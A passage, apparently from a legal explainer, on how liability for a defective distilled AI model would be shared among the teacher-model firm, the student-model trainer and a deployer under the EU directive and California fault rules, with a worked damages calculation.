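Skipping tests can also make a defect easier to prove under the directive, but only if a mandatory safety rule required the tests. Freshfields argues that the AI Act's requirements on robustness and training data can set the safety standard a product must meet. But many small student models fall outside the strictest of those requirements, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

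If B broke A's terms, A can sue B, but the breach does not automatically defeat the customer's claim. Under the directive, a liable company cannot reduce what it owes her by blaming a third party or by relying on a contract. California divides some of the loss according to fault. Suppose a jury in a negligence case assigns 60 percent of the fault to B, 30 percent to C and 10 percent to A, and awards $50,000 for financial losses and $200,000 for pain. Each firm is liable for all of the financial loss but only for its own share of the rest, so the most A could have to pay her is

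$50,000 + (10% × $200,000) = $70,000

A could then try to recover part of that from B and C.

If the fault arose only in B's training, A's model did not cause the injury, even though it has the same fault. This could happen if B added other data that taught the student to delete records, or repeatedly trained the student on its own answers. B and C would remain liable. To blame A, they would need evidence that A's outputs contributed to the fault, and B is most likely to have that evidence.
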